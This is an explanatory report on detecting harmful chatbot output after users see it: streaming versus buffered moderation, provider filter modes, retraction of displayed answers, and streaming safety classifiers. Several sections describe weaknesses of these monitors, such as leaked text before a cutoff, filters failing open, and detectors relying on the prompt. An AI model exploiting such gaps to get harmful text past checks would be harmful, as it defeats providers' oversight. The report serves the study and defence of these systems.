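# Detecting harmful AI outputs after they have reached the user

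## What it means to detect harmful output after delivery

Post-hoc detection means recognising an AI system's output as harmful after the user has received it. The term is used mostly for large language models, the systems behind chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their providers forbid certain uses, including help with weapons or malware, and run checks to enforce these rules. Some checks run before the user sees an answer. Others run on stored conversations hours or days later, when the provider can no longer take the answer back but can still block the same method in future or close the user's account.

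The defence in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a provider can detect harmful outputs "through post-hoc analysis after they have been generated and sent to users", but not while the model is producing them. The paper suggests three possible reasons. The service may stream its answers, sending each piece to the user while the model is still writing the rest. Reviewing every output may take too much computing power. Or the review method may be slow, as human evaluation is.

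The wording is tentative (the limitation "may stem from" these factors), and the paper does not measure how often the limitation holds. It is a modelling assumption that lets the paper focus on how well a few detected attacks help to block later ones. In the experiments, a classifier built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model labels which answers were harmful. The paper treats these labels as ground truth, so it assumes that detection is correct as well as late.

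"Post-hoc" also has a looser meaning in this field. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on safeguards for streamed text, uses the word for any detector that waits for the complete prompt or response. Such a detector can still run before the user sees anything if the service holds the response back. This report uses "post-hoc" as Peng and colleagues do, for detection after the user already has the text.

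### How a chat service handles one request

When a user sends a message, many services first check it with an input classifier, a model that judges the message before the main model answers it. If the message passes, the main model writes its answer one token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the full answer does not exist until the model has written the last token. An output classifier judges the answer, either whole or while the model is writing it. The service displays the text and usually keeps a copy of the exchange in a log.

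Providers place these checks at different points. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared services that filter only the input, only the response, or both. Filtering only the response blocked the fewest useful answers, while filtering both let fewer harmful ones through. But a filter that waits for the complete response delays streaming. Peng and colleagues therefore put their defences on the input side, where a check adds very little delay and the answer can stream as usual. However, an input classifier has to predict the model's response from the request alone.

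A third design checks the answer as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that pairs an input classifier with an output classifier. The output classifier updates its score at every token and stops the stream when the score gets too high.

The log is used after delivery. In its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft runs algorithms over each customer's usage to check, among other things, how often and how severely the customer's prompts and the model's answers trigger the content classifiers. Authorised employees may then assess the flagged material.

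### Attacks, errors and thresholds

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its training and safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful questions in a domain. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer.

Detectors miss some harmful items and flag some harmless ones. Most produce a score, and the provider picks a detection threshold, so that the detector flags any item that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. The share of flags that are false also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

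Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers in a day, and attackers send 400 of the requests. The main model refuses 300 of these and answers 100 harmfully, so the attack success rate is 25% and the base rate of harmful answers is 0.1%. An output classifier that catches 95% of harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%, would flag 95 harmful answers and 999 harmless ones, and miss five harmful ones. The 95% detection rate is realistic, at least for clear-cut material. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 moderation systems, and the best of them detected 93 to 96% of harmful items in test sets that left out borderline content.

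If these flags block answers, the attack success rate falls to 5 in 400, or 1.25%, and 999 innocent users lose an answer. If the same classifier runs overnight on the log, it finds the same 95 harmful answers, but the attack success rate for that day stays at 25% because the attackers already have what they asked for. The innocent users notice nothing, but the false positives add work for the reviewers, who have to check 1,094 flagged conversations, of which fewer than one in eleven is harmful.

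Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At a higher threshold, the classifier might flag only 0.1% of harmless answers but catch only 80% of harmful ones, leaving about 100 false alarms and 20 misses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the opposite choice. The company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. More legitimate users were refused so that the classifiers would miss fewer dangerous requests.

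### The timeline, and four things a provider can do

Five moments matter in the life of a harmful answer:

1. The user sends the request.
2. The service shows the first token of the answer.
3. The service shows the last token.
4. The provider, or one of its automated systems, recognises the harm.
5. The provider changes its defence so that the same attack fails.

The first three always happen in this order. Recognition can happen at almost any point after the request, and its timing determines what the provider can still do about that answer.

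| Act | When recognition comes | What the user has by then |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Before the first token appears | Nothing |
| Stopping midway | Between the first and the last token | The beginning of the answer |
| Retracting | Shortly after display | The answer, until it disappears from the screen |
| Recognising later | Hours or days after display | The answer, for good |

To withhold harmful text, a service needs a blocking check, which must pass before the user sees the text it covers. A blocking check on the complete answer makes every user wait, including the great majority who asked for nothing harmful. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a service that judges only complete answers either delays them all or leaks the harmful ones before withdrawing them. When a service stops an answer midway, the check blocks the remaining text,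 but detection is post-hoc for the sentences already on the screen, if only by a second or so.

Detecting harmful output is also separate from what the provider does about it, even when software handles both. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their classifiers and offered money for universal jailbreaks. In one report that at first looked like a successful attack, the classifier had flagged the harmful content, but an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the flag.

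The discussion so far concerns a single answer, but a jailbreak that works once usually works again. The exposure window is the time from the first successful use of a jailbreak until it no longer works. It consists of the detection delay, which lasts until the provider recognises what is happening, and the repair delay, which lasts from then until the changed defence is in place. If the 100 harmful answers a day in the example all come from one jailbreak, and the provider notices after one day and takes another seven to repair the defence, 800 harmful answers get through. If the provider noticed immediately but the repair still took seven days, 700 would get through.

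Repair times of that order are realistic. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending on the threat (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

A case from June 2026 shows that the window can also close without a repair. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. By June 12 the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards, and it imposed export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier and restored access on July 1. The repair took more than two weeks, but the suspension meant the public could have used the technique for about three days at most. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time, which still leaves some chance of success,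 so saying that a technique "no longer works" always involves some cut-off. The company judged this bypass to be minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

### Three cases

The definitions should give clear answers for real systems, and mostly they do.

Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for the broadcaster DW. When asked in English about the camps in Xinjiang, DeepSeek displayed a detailed answer, deleted it two seconds later and suggested changing the subject. The answer was politically sensitive in China and not harmful in the sense used here, but deleting it after display is retraction, which counts as post-hoc detection with a very short delay. The reporter could still give the length of the deleted answer, 677 words, and quote phrases from it, so retraction does little against a user who wants to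 keep the text. It may do more for someone who came across disturbing material by accident and had not read far. On the Tiananmen question, DeepSeek began an answer, broke off and replaced it, so one product can both stop an answer midway and retract what it has shown.

When a monitoring system flags a conversation overnight, nothing changes on the user's screen, but the provider learns something about a jailbreak and an account. Anthropic's 2025 plan includes such offline monitors. They perform better than the real-time classifiers because they can use more time and computing power, but Anthropic concedes that they do not allow it to intervene immediately in a specific case. When detection happens overnight and repair takes days to weeks, the repair delay makes up most of the exposure window.

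The definitions fit less well when the harmful output is a command from an AI agent, a model that uses tools to do things like run programs, edit files and send messages. The damage happens when the command runs, whether or not the user reads it. Hu and colleagues note that a filter on the response cannot prevent tool actions that execute before the check. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads while working for an innocent user.

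For agents, then, delivery has to mean the moment the command takes effect, so "command run" replaces "last token shown" on the timeline. Retraction depends on whether the action can be reversed. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back a leaked password. A late check can still limit what follows. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of such injections, describes a defence that inspects a tool's output after the call, masks any secrets before they reach the transcript or the user, and uses the evidence in later decisions in the same session.

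### The argument for relying on late detection

A provider that leans on post-hoc detection is relying, openly or not, on three premises:

1. Some harmful output cannot be judged in time.
2. It can be judged later.
3. What the provider learns later can prevent enough further harm.

The first premise, that some harmful output gets past detection during generation, is weaker than the assumption Peng and colleagues made, which rules out such detection altogether. Their assumption is false of current systems. Within months of *Rapid Response*, Sharma and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on that paper, had a classifier that scored streamed answers token by token and required 23.7% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a successor with less than a fortieth of the computing overhead of another design in the same paper. In 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found no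 universal jailbreak that consistently drew detailed answers to all its target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Computing overhead is therefore a weaker reason not to check output during generation than it was in 2024. The first premise still stands, because Anthropic itself considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

More time helps with the second premise, up to a point. A slower and stronger monitor can reread a whole conversation, and a human expert can review the hard cases. But some requests read the same whoever sends them. Anthropic holds that legitimate and harmful exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Transcripts often omit this information, and a reviewer can't recover it by rereading them.

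Most of the disagreement is likely to be about the third premise, especially the word "enough". Peng and colleagues concede that rapid updates may be inadequate where a single malicious output can directly cause substantial harm. They expect such updates to work better where each failure does little damage, or where the attacker needs a long series of exchanges with the model. A provider can catch an attacker in the second week if the attacker needs weekly help for three months, but not before an attacker who needs only one answer has received it.

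Anthropic places the most serious misuse in the second group. After consulting biosecurity experts, it concluded that AI would increase the risk from weapons of mass destruction mostly by assisting with long processes that require repeated interactions. If that is right, late detection could still help against the most serious misuse. The company has withheld the details of the scenarios behind this judgement to avoid encouraging attempts, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

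## How streaming puts text in front of the user before it is checked

Streaming lets the user see the start of an answer much sooner, although the whole answer takes just as long to finish. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that adds safety checks to language models, gives timings for 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token took 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it, and the slowest request without streaming took 7.4 seconds. The test was small and used "a very basic timing script", but a difference in this direction is expected because, without streaming, the user waits for the model to write the whole answer.

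Companies that build these services tend to assume that users dislike waiting. pranav_pratik (2025) writes in *Real‑Time AI Streaming with Azure OpenAI and SignalR*, a post on a Microsoft developer blog, that waiting for a full answer "feels slow and breaks engagement". That is plausible, but NVIDIA's timings measure only the length of the wait, not how users feel about it.

Streaming makes checking harder because a detector needs some text to judge and time to judge it. The service can hold the whole answer until the check is complete, or it can hold a short buffer, checking and releasing one chunk at a time. It can also show each word as the model writes it and run the check in parallel, but then a warning may come after the user has seen the harmful part.

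### Delay and exposure

Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 80 tokens a second, a token averages four characters, and an answer runs to 600 tokens, or about 450 words. Each check takes a tenth of a second. For each choice, the table shows the extra wait before the first words appear, compared with streaming without checks. The last column shows how much harmful text a user could still see even when the detector works correctly.

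| Choice | Extra wait | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 7.6 seconds | Nothing |
| Hold 200 tokens at a time | 2.6 seconds | Earlier chunks that passed the check |
| Hold 50 characters at a time | 0.26 seconds | Earlier chunks that passed the check |
| Show at once, with a warning within 1,000 characters | None | About 250 tokens from the violation onwards |
| Show at once, check at the end | None | The whole answer |

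The model's speed is invented, but the other figures come from real products. NVIDIA's toolkit works in chunks of 200 tokens by default. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives 50 characters as the default interval between checks for agents on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* recommends a fast service to developers who want each check to take less than a tenth of a second. The 1,000-character limit comes from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI.

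A warning guaranteed within 1,000 characters can arrive about 250 tokens after the violation, assuming four characters to a token. The model writes that many tokens in just over three seconds. They amount to nearly 190 words, enough for a password, a home address or a short set of instructions. If the model were twice as fast, someone reading along would see the warning in half the time, but someone saving the text would still get the same 250 tokens.

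When a system holds text in a buffer to check it, the user waits mostly for the first chunk. While the user reads that chunk, the model writes the second and the detector checks it. At 80 tokens a second, the model produces about 60 words a second, far faster than anyone can read, so later chunks arrive before the reader needs them.

This works only if the detector checks text as fast as the model produces it. With 50-character chunks, the model fills a new one every 0.16 seconds, so a detector that took a second per chunk would fall further behind unless the service ran several checks at once. A slow detector therefore needs larger chunks. Larger chunks can also save money. At the pay-as-you-go prices in Alibaba Cloud's *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model*, checking every 200 tokens costs two and a half times as much as checking every 500.

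Another weakness of small chunks is that harm can spread across several of them. A sentence may start in one chunk and end in the next, so that neither half looks harmful alone. To address this, NVIDIA's toolkit includes the last 50 tokens of each chunk in the next check. Alibaba Cloud describes a sliding window, in which the detector rereads the most recent text each time a few more characters arrive. Both methods help the detector judge the newest text, but neither can take back what the service has already released. If the fourth chunk shows that the first three were part of something harmful, the user has already received those three.

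### What the providers offer

Most large providers hold text back by default until it has been checked. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the standard mode for Azure OpenAI collects the model's output in a buffer, filters it and returns it in chunks. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar default for Bedrock, called synchronous mode. Guardrails, OpenAI's software for adding checks to an application, is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, it does not stream by default, and the user sees nothing until every check has finished.

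In NVIDIA's toolkit, developers must enable streaming for output that will be checked. When they do, a setting named stream_first is on by default. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains that the user then receives each chunk before the check runs on it. If a chunk fails the check, the stream ends with an error message, but the user keeps the tokens already received. With the setting off, the user never sees a blocked chunk but waits longer for the first words.

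The other providers offer parallel checking as an option. Microsoft's version, the Asynchronous Filter, returns each token immediately and stops the stream when it finds a violation. Microsoft guarantees a signal within roughly 1,000 characters, and its own sample shows that the delay can come close to that limit. In the sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter for copyrighted text ends the stream with a flag that covers characters 65 to 1,056. The positions are approximate, but such flags apply only to text already sent, so the user could have received more than 900 characters before the stream stopped.

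In Bedrock's asynchronous mode, AWS blocks the chunks that follow a detection, but the user keeps those already sent. This mode also cannot mask sensitive information such as phone numbers, presumably because masking must happen before the user sees the text. OpenAI warns that when streaming is on, violating content "may briefly appear" before a check takes effect.

In 2024 Microsoft offered parallel checking, through its Asynchronous Filter, only as a preview for customers it had approved for modified filtering. It has since opened the feature to all customers, according to its later guide *Content streaming*. Microsoft still recommends the default mode for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants.

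Developers have a reason to switch to the Asynchronous Filter even where the default would suit them better. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit that many applications could use with Azure, addresses the complaint that text arrives slowly and "in big chunks". It suggests turning on the Asynchronous Filter, a fix reported by users, or using smoothStream, a function that evens out how text appears on the screen. If the complaint is mainly about text appearing in blocks, smoothing solves it without showing users unchecked text.

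Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what the models write, provided the customers take specified precautions. Since May 21, 2024, under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, this promise has not covered text that the asynchronous filter flags retroactively. It covers code flagged retroactively only if the customer follows the licence that the filter cites. In the default mode, the filter can block a passage before delivery, but a customer who chooses the asynchronous filter for speed takes on the legal risk of passages it catches late. These terms deal only with intellectual property and contain no similar clause for dangerous instructions.

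Some software that routes requests to models checks a streamed answer only after it ends. Portkey collects the full streamed answer, runs its checks and sends the results as one more message, leaving any action to the customer's application. Apache APISIX can check text in batches during the stream, but by default it adds a risk rating to the final packet. On one interface, Cloudflare evaluates a streamed answer and logs the verdict without enforcing it, while on the other it holds the answer until it is complete and delivers it in one piece. Alibaba Cloud warns against assembling the full text before checking it, since users may see harmful content long before the review.

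Even a buffered service can deliver unchecked text. If Azure's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still goes through without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The response then includes an error message, which the customer's software has to look for. Microsoft has chosen to keep the service running instead of refusing every request while the filter is unavailable. This limits how long a user waits for a check but leaves the user less protected.

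### Taking back text already shown

A service that shows text before checking it can try to remove the harmful part later. Alibaba Cloud tells developers to stop generation as soon as a check finds a threat, and to remove any harmful text from the screen or replace it with a prepared response. Microsoft's Azure stops the stream and sends a signal, but the customer's application has to hide the text. If the developer hasn't written code to do this, the harmful text stays on the screen.

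DeepSeek also deleted answers on topics other than the Xinjiang camps. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported for Fortune that both the app and the website deleted answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or the suppression of the Uyghurs. Li also saw DeepSeek delete a 662-word English answer on whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, and an 800-word one on Tibet. A service could likewise delete dangerous instructions after displaying them.

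Meyer also ran a much smaller DeepSeek model on a laptop, and it answered questions about both Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. That fits the idea that separate software around the online model does the deleting, but the comparison is imperfect because the laptop version was a different model.

Retraction protects a casual reader more when the harmful passage comes later in the answer. Suppose the same illustrative model begins a harmful passage 200 words into an answer. It reaches that point after 3.3 seconds, and a warning that takes the full 1,000 characters arrives about three seconds later. By then, someone reading four words a second has read about 26 words and is still far from the passage. The margin shrinks if the harm is in the first sentence or if the reader skips ahead.

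Retraction can also delete the text from the saved conversation, so that the user cannot return to it later or share it by link. If the service also removes the text from the conversation history given to the model, the model will not build on it in its next answer. Hiding the text only on the screen has none of these effects.

Anyone who expects the text to be deleted, including an attacker, can keep it by recording the screen. Futurism reported on a Reddit user's recording that showed DeepSeek's answer about the "Tank Man" photograph before it vanished.

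Retraction is even harder when the text goes to a program. Many customers reach a model through an API, which returns the answer to their software as data. By the time the warning comes, the software may have saved the first paragraph to a file, emailed it to someone or, in a voice assistant, read it aloud. Retraction also depends on the receiving software doing as the provider asks, and an attacker who wrote that software can ignore the signal. The provider does control the stream, however, and can stop sending text whatever the receiving program does.

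### What "infeasible" means for streaming

Streaming alone does not prevent a provider from detecting harmful output before the user sees it, though Peng and colleagues gave it as one reason a provider might be unable to. Microsoft and AWS check streamed text before delivery by default, and a small buffer with a fast detector adds perhaps a quarter of a second. When a service shows text before checking it, someone has decided that avoiding the delay is worth exposing users to unchecked text. On Azure, the customer makes that decision and may know much less about jailbreaks than Microsoft does.

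Lin (2026), in *Synchronous and asynchronous content filtering*, a patent granted to the software company Salesforce, describes a system in which some detectors block text before display and others remove it afterwards. A user might want hate speech blocked in advance but accept having profanity removed later. Each detector can have its own buffer, for example five tokens for profanity and 20 for factual accuracy. When the answer is complete, the system checks it again as a whole, and it may disable buttons on the user's screen in the meantime. That could stop someone from acting on a draft too early, although Lin presents it as a way of telling the user that a final check is under way.

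A service could also vary the delay by request. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers can choose a filter configuration for each call, and that configuration includes the streaming mode. An application could therefore buffer the answers to requests that look risky and show the rest immediately. If it held one answer in a hundred for the full 7.6 seconds of the example, the average wait would rise by less than a tenth of a second. This approach depends on choosing the right answers to hold. The input classifier may miss a good jailbreak, and the application would then show the answer immediately.

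Some of the problem would remain even if users were happy to wait a second or two. A buffer helps only if the detector can recognise harm from the buffered text and what came before it. An answer may open with pages of ordinary chemistry and turn dangerous only near the end, or its purpose may become clear only when its parts are read together. Then the service has to hold back nearly the whole answer or accept that some of it will reach the user. The amount of text a detector needs is a technical limit, but training on unfinished answers can reduce it. The detector that Li and colleagues built needed only the first 18% of a response on average.

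## Detectors that judge unfinished text

A detector can check an answer while the model is writing it and stop the stream as soon as harm appears. This challenges the case for relying on late detection, which assumes that a provider cannot judge some harmful output in time. Several research groups have built such detectors since 2025. In the groups' own timing tests, the detectors catch more than nine in ten harmful answers, often within the first few dozen words.

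A provider can also learn things from the answer that it can't learn from the prompt alone. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven open models. The prompt's label matched the answer's label in only about half the pairs, and many prompts that a filter would have rejected got a safe answer.

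### Why fragments are hard to judge

Most safety classifiers learn from complete answers, each with a single label. On a live stream, such a classifier has to judge unfinished text, which it never saw in training. The text so far may also not show whether the answer will be harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that opens with what someone would first need to synthesise a compound. It could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

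A detector on a stream can therefore go wrong in two extra ways. It can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful answer after the user has seen the harmful part. Waiting for more text prevents some needless stops but lets more harmful text through.

Checking repeatedly also creates more chances for a false alarm, and one false alarm is enough to cut off the answer. If a detector checked each answer 16 times, and each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it would stop about 15% of harmless answers. Real checks are not independent, because each one rereads the earlier text, so the true figure would be lower, though still above 1%.

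Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it judged them whole and 36.8% when it judged them piece by piece, even though it took ten flags for an answer to count. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in published classifiers. On the paper's own test set, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, Meta's LlamaGuard 3 flagged 59% of harmless answers at least once when judging them piece by piece.

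Training on unfinished answers removes much of the problem. When Yu and colleagues added them to their own detector's training data, it caught 89% of harmful answers almost immediately on one benchmark, up from 61%. *NExT-Guard* argues instead that a good whole-answer classifier's internal states already contain signals about individual tokens, which a monitor can read without new labels. If so, the weakness is in how the classifier reaches its verdict rather than in what it has learned.

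### Labelling every token

The Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues published in June 2025, learns from labels on individual tokens as well as on whole answers. Since no suitable data existed, they built FineHarm, which contains 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Some answers came from an existing dataset and others from a model without safety training. A vote among three moderation tools determined whether each newly generated answer was labelled harmful. A language model then split the answers into sentences and labelled each sentence.

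The researchers used grammar to turn sentence labels into word labels. In a harmful sentence, they labelled words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, and ignored function words such as "of" and "the". This is crude, because an innocent noun in a harmful sentence also gets a harmful label. They tried two other methods, including asking a language model to delete words until the answer became harmless, but the grammar rule worked best.

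The monitor has two scorers during training. The token scorer estimates, at each token, how likely the answer is to be harmful given the prompt and the text so far. The holistic scorer scores the complete answer. Training jointly reduces errors in the token scores, errors in the whole-answer scores and disagreement between the two.

The disagreement term, or consistency loss, is based on the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. Let *h* be the holistic scorer's probability that the answer is harmful, and *m* the highest score of any token. The rule holds with probability 1 − *h* + *hm*, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If *h* is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the probability is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. If one token scores 0.9, the probability rises to 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.09. When *h* is zero, the loss is zero even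 if a token scores high, so the token labels have to prevent that mistake. Without the consistency loss, the largest monitor missed 7.6% of harmful answers instead of 2.8%.

In use, the monitor runs without the holistic scorer, since there is no complete answer to score. It counts the tokens that score above a threshold and stops the stream when the count reaches a set number, which was four in the main tests. Raising this number from one to ten increased precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, from about 84% to 98%. But it reduced recall, the share of harmful answers that the monitor flags, from about 99% to 91%.

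Researchers usually combine precision and recall in one number called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is high only if both are high. A detector with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 64%, below the ordinary average of the two, 70%.

The researchers tested the monitor on a tenth of FineHarm that they had kept out of training. The largest version had an F1 of 97.5, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless ones. A whole-answer detector of the same size scored 92.8, but a smaller whole-answer detector scored 98.2, so the monitor roughly matches whole-answer detection and probably does not beat it. The monitor could do worse on unfamiliar material, because the test answers came from the same collection as the training answers.

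The monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of the text and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average, it caught them 18% of the way through. Harmful answers in FineHarm are about 415 words long, so 18% is roughly 75 words. If the service shows each word immediately, the user has already seen those 75 words when the monitor catches the answer.

### Predicting where the answer is going

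A detector can also try to predict whether the text still to come will be harmful. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best-known open detector for streams, labels each token of the answer as safe, unsafe or controversial, which is not quite the same thing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model with two classification heads, small output layers that turn its internal states into labels. One head labels the answer's tokens and the other labels the user's prompt.

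To train the second head, the Qwen team had to find where each harmful answer turned harmful. They had models write several continuations from each point in an answer, and another model judged them. The turning point was the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe, subject to a final check by a language model. The team treated every token before that point as safe.

StreamGuard drops the turning point and trains on the forecast itself. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, built its training data in four steps:

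1. Take an answer to an unsafe prompt and cut it off at some token.
2. Have four language models write four continuations each.
3. Score each of the 16 completed answers for harm, from 0 to 1.
4. Use the average score as the target for that cut-off point.

If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the prompt and the unfinished answer, so it does not need to generate continuations when it runs. The predicted score is high for an opening that nearly always leads to harmful instructions, even before the first instruction appears, and low for an opening such as "The", even if that answer later turns out to be harmful.

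Sharma and colleagues had used a simpler target for their output classifier, giving every unfinished version of an answer the label of the finished one. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks harmless openings as unsafe, but the same openings also occur in harmless answers, which weakens the objection. A classifier trained on "The" with both labels should learn something close to their average, which is also a forecast of whether the finished answer will be harmful. StreamGuard gets a less noisy estimate by averaging 16 continuations of the same text, but this takes more computing time during training, and the mistakes of the model that scores the continuations carry over into the estimate.

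Across six benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9 for judging answers, against 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size. If precision and recall were equal, StreamGuard would catch 819 of every 1,000 harmful answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream 804. The lead is small, and Qwen3Guard-Stream did better on one of the six benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 81.0, higher than its 8-billion-parameter version. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers scored 83.6, so judging unfinished text still lowers F1 by about two points.

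A separate test measured timing on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless answers chosen to resemble harmful ones.

Without a buffer, the user may already have read the marked sentence even when a detection counts as "in time". StreamGuard reacted sooner when it was trained on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average. This reduced misses to 3.8% but raised false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8%.

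The detectors measured were fast enough to keep up with a model that writes 80 tokens a second. They took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds for each decision, while such a model takes 12.5 milliseconds for each token.

### Releasing text in checked pieces

SentGuard, from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, combines a detector trained on unfinished answers with the kind of small buffer that cloud providers already use. It processes text in pieces that average about ten tokens, splitting at commas as well as at the ends of sentences.

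SentGuard checks each piece together with all the earlier ones while the model writes the next, and shows the piece only if it passes. Each check takes 36 milliseconds on average. A model that writes 80 tokens a second needs 125 milliseconds for a piece, so every check except the last finishes before the model completes the next piece, and the whole answer arrives only 36 milliseconds later than it would without checks.

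To train SentGuard, Yu and colleagues cut about 9,000 conversations at various points, more often near where the harm began, which gave them some 61,500 examples. SentGuard labels each unfinished answer safe, uncertain or unsafe. In the main tests, an "uncertain" label was enough to stop the stream.

Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard detected 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two pieces and 97.4% within the first six. When it detected harm within two pieces, the user saw at most one piece, which is seven or eight words long.

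On all five benchmarks, SentGuard needed roughly 16 to 23 tokens before deciding, as calculated from the share of the text it needed and the number of tokens that early stopping saved. That share ranged from 4.7% on one benchmark to 26.7% on another, where the answers are much shorter. A percentage can therefore make a detector look faster just because the answers in the test are long.

SentGuard wrongly stopped 7.4% of harmless answers on average. In the earlier example of 100,000 answers a day, that rate would interrupt about 7,400 harmless ones. The rate should be lower in everyday traffic, because these benchmarks contain many harmless answers on sensitive subjects. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tuned for deployment increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of real conversations, although these classifiers covered only chemical weapons.

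| | Streaming Content Monitor | StreamGuard | SentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the version tested | 7 billion parameters | 8 billion | 4 billion |
| Main test | Held-out tenth of FineHarm | Six benchmarks, plus 813 harmful answers for timing | Five benchmarks |
| F1 | 97.5 | 81.9 | 88.7, on complete answers |
| Harmful answers missed | 2.8% | 4.9% in the timing test | At most 2.6% |
| Harmless answers stopped | 2.3% | 4.5%, on answers chosen to be confusing | 7.4% |
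| Text read before a decision | 18% on average | Up to the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases | About 16 to 23 tokens |

The columns do not give a ranking, since the tests differ in material and in what they count as harmful.

### Harm that starts late

In most of these tests, the harm starts at the beginning of the answer, which makes early detection easier. In the timing test for StreamGuard, the marked sentence was the first sentence of the answer in 91% of cases. Lenin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first set of training data for their detector, HaloGuard 2.0, where 97.8% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token. *PGuard* (2026) reports that, of the harmful answers its detector caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. This result is impressive only if the harm in those answers began after the first line.

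A detector trained on such data can do well by judging only the prompt if harmful prompts usually lead to answers that are harmful from the start. To test for this, Lenin and colleagues gave a detector pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. It judged both answers correctly in only 13.9% of pairs.

This shortcut matters most for jailbreaks. A request disguised well enough to fool the input classifier may also fool an output classifier that relies mainly on the request, in which case the second check adds little.

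Lenin and colleagues corrected the fault by training the detector on 106,043 more answers. Half of the harmful answers in this set began harmlessly. They then averaged the weights of the old and new detectors. F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. The shortcut therefore comes at least partly from the training data, which a provider can change.

Better tests would also help. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, points out that a single label for a complete answer does not record when the harm began. The team built a benchmark that checks whether a detector raises no alarm during a harmless opening and reacts promptly once the harm begins. The report also notes that the token labels in FineHarm come from a rule of thumb, so measurements of a detector's timing on that dataset are only as exact as the rule.

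A detector can decide early and still be wrong. Mishra and colleagues found that a detector did almost as well with about a third of an answer as with the whole text. But their best F1 was only 80.7, so the missing text was not the main source of error.

### What leaks before the cut

A provider also needs to know whether the text shown before a detector stopped the answer was already useful to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues examined this in an appendix to their January 2025 paper, using 10,000 answers from automated jailbreak attempts on chemical weapons questions. Their input and output classifiers together blocked 96.7% of the attempts.

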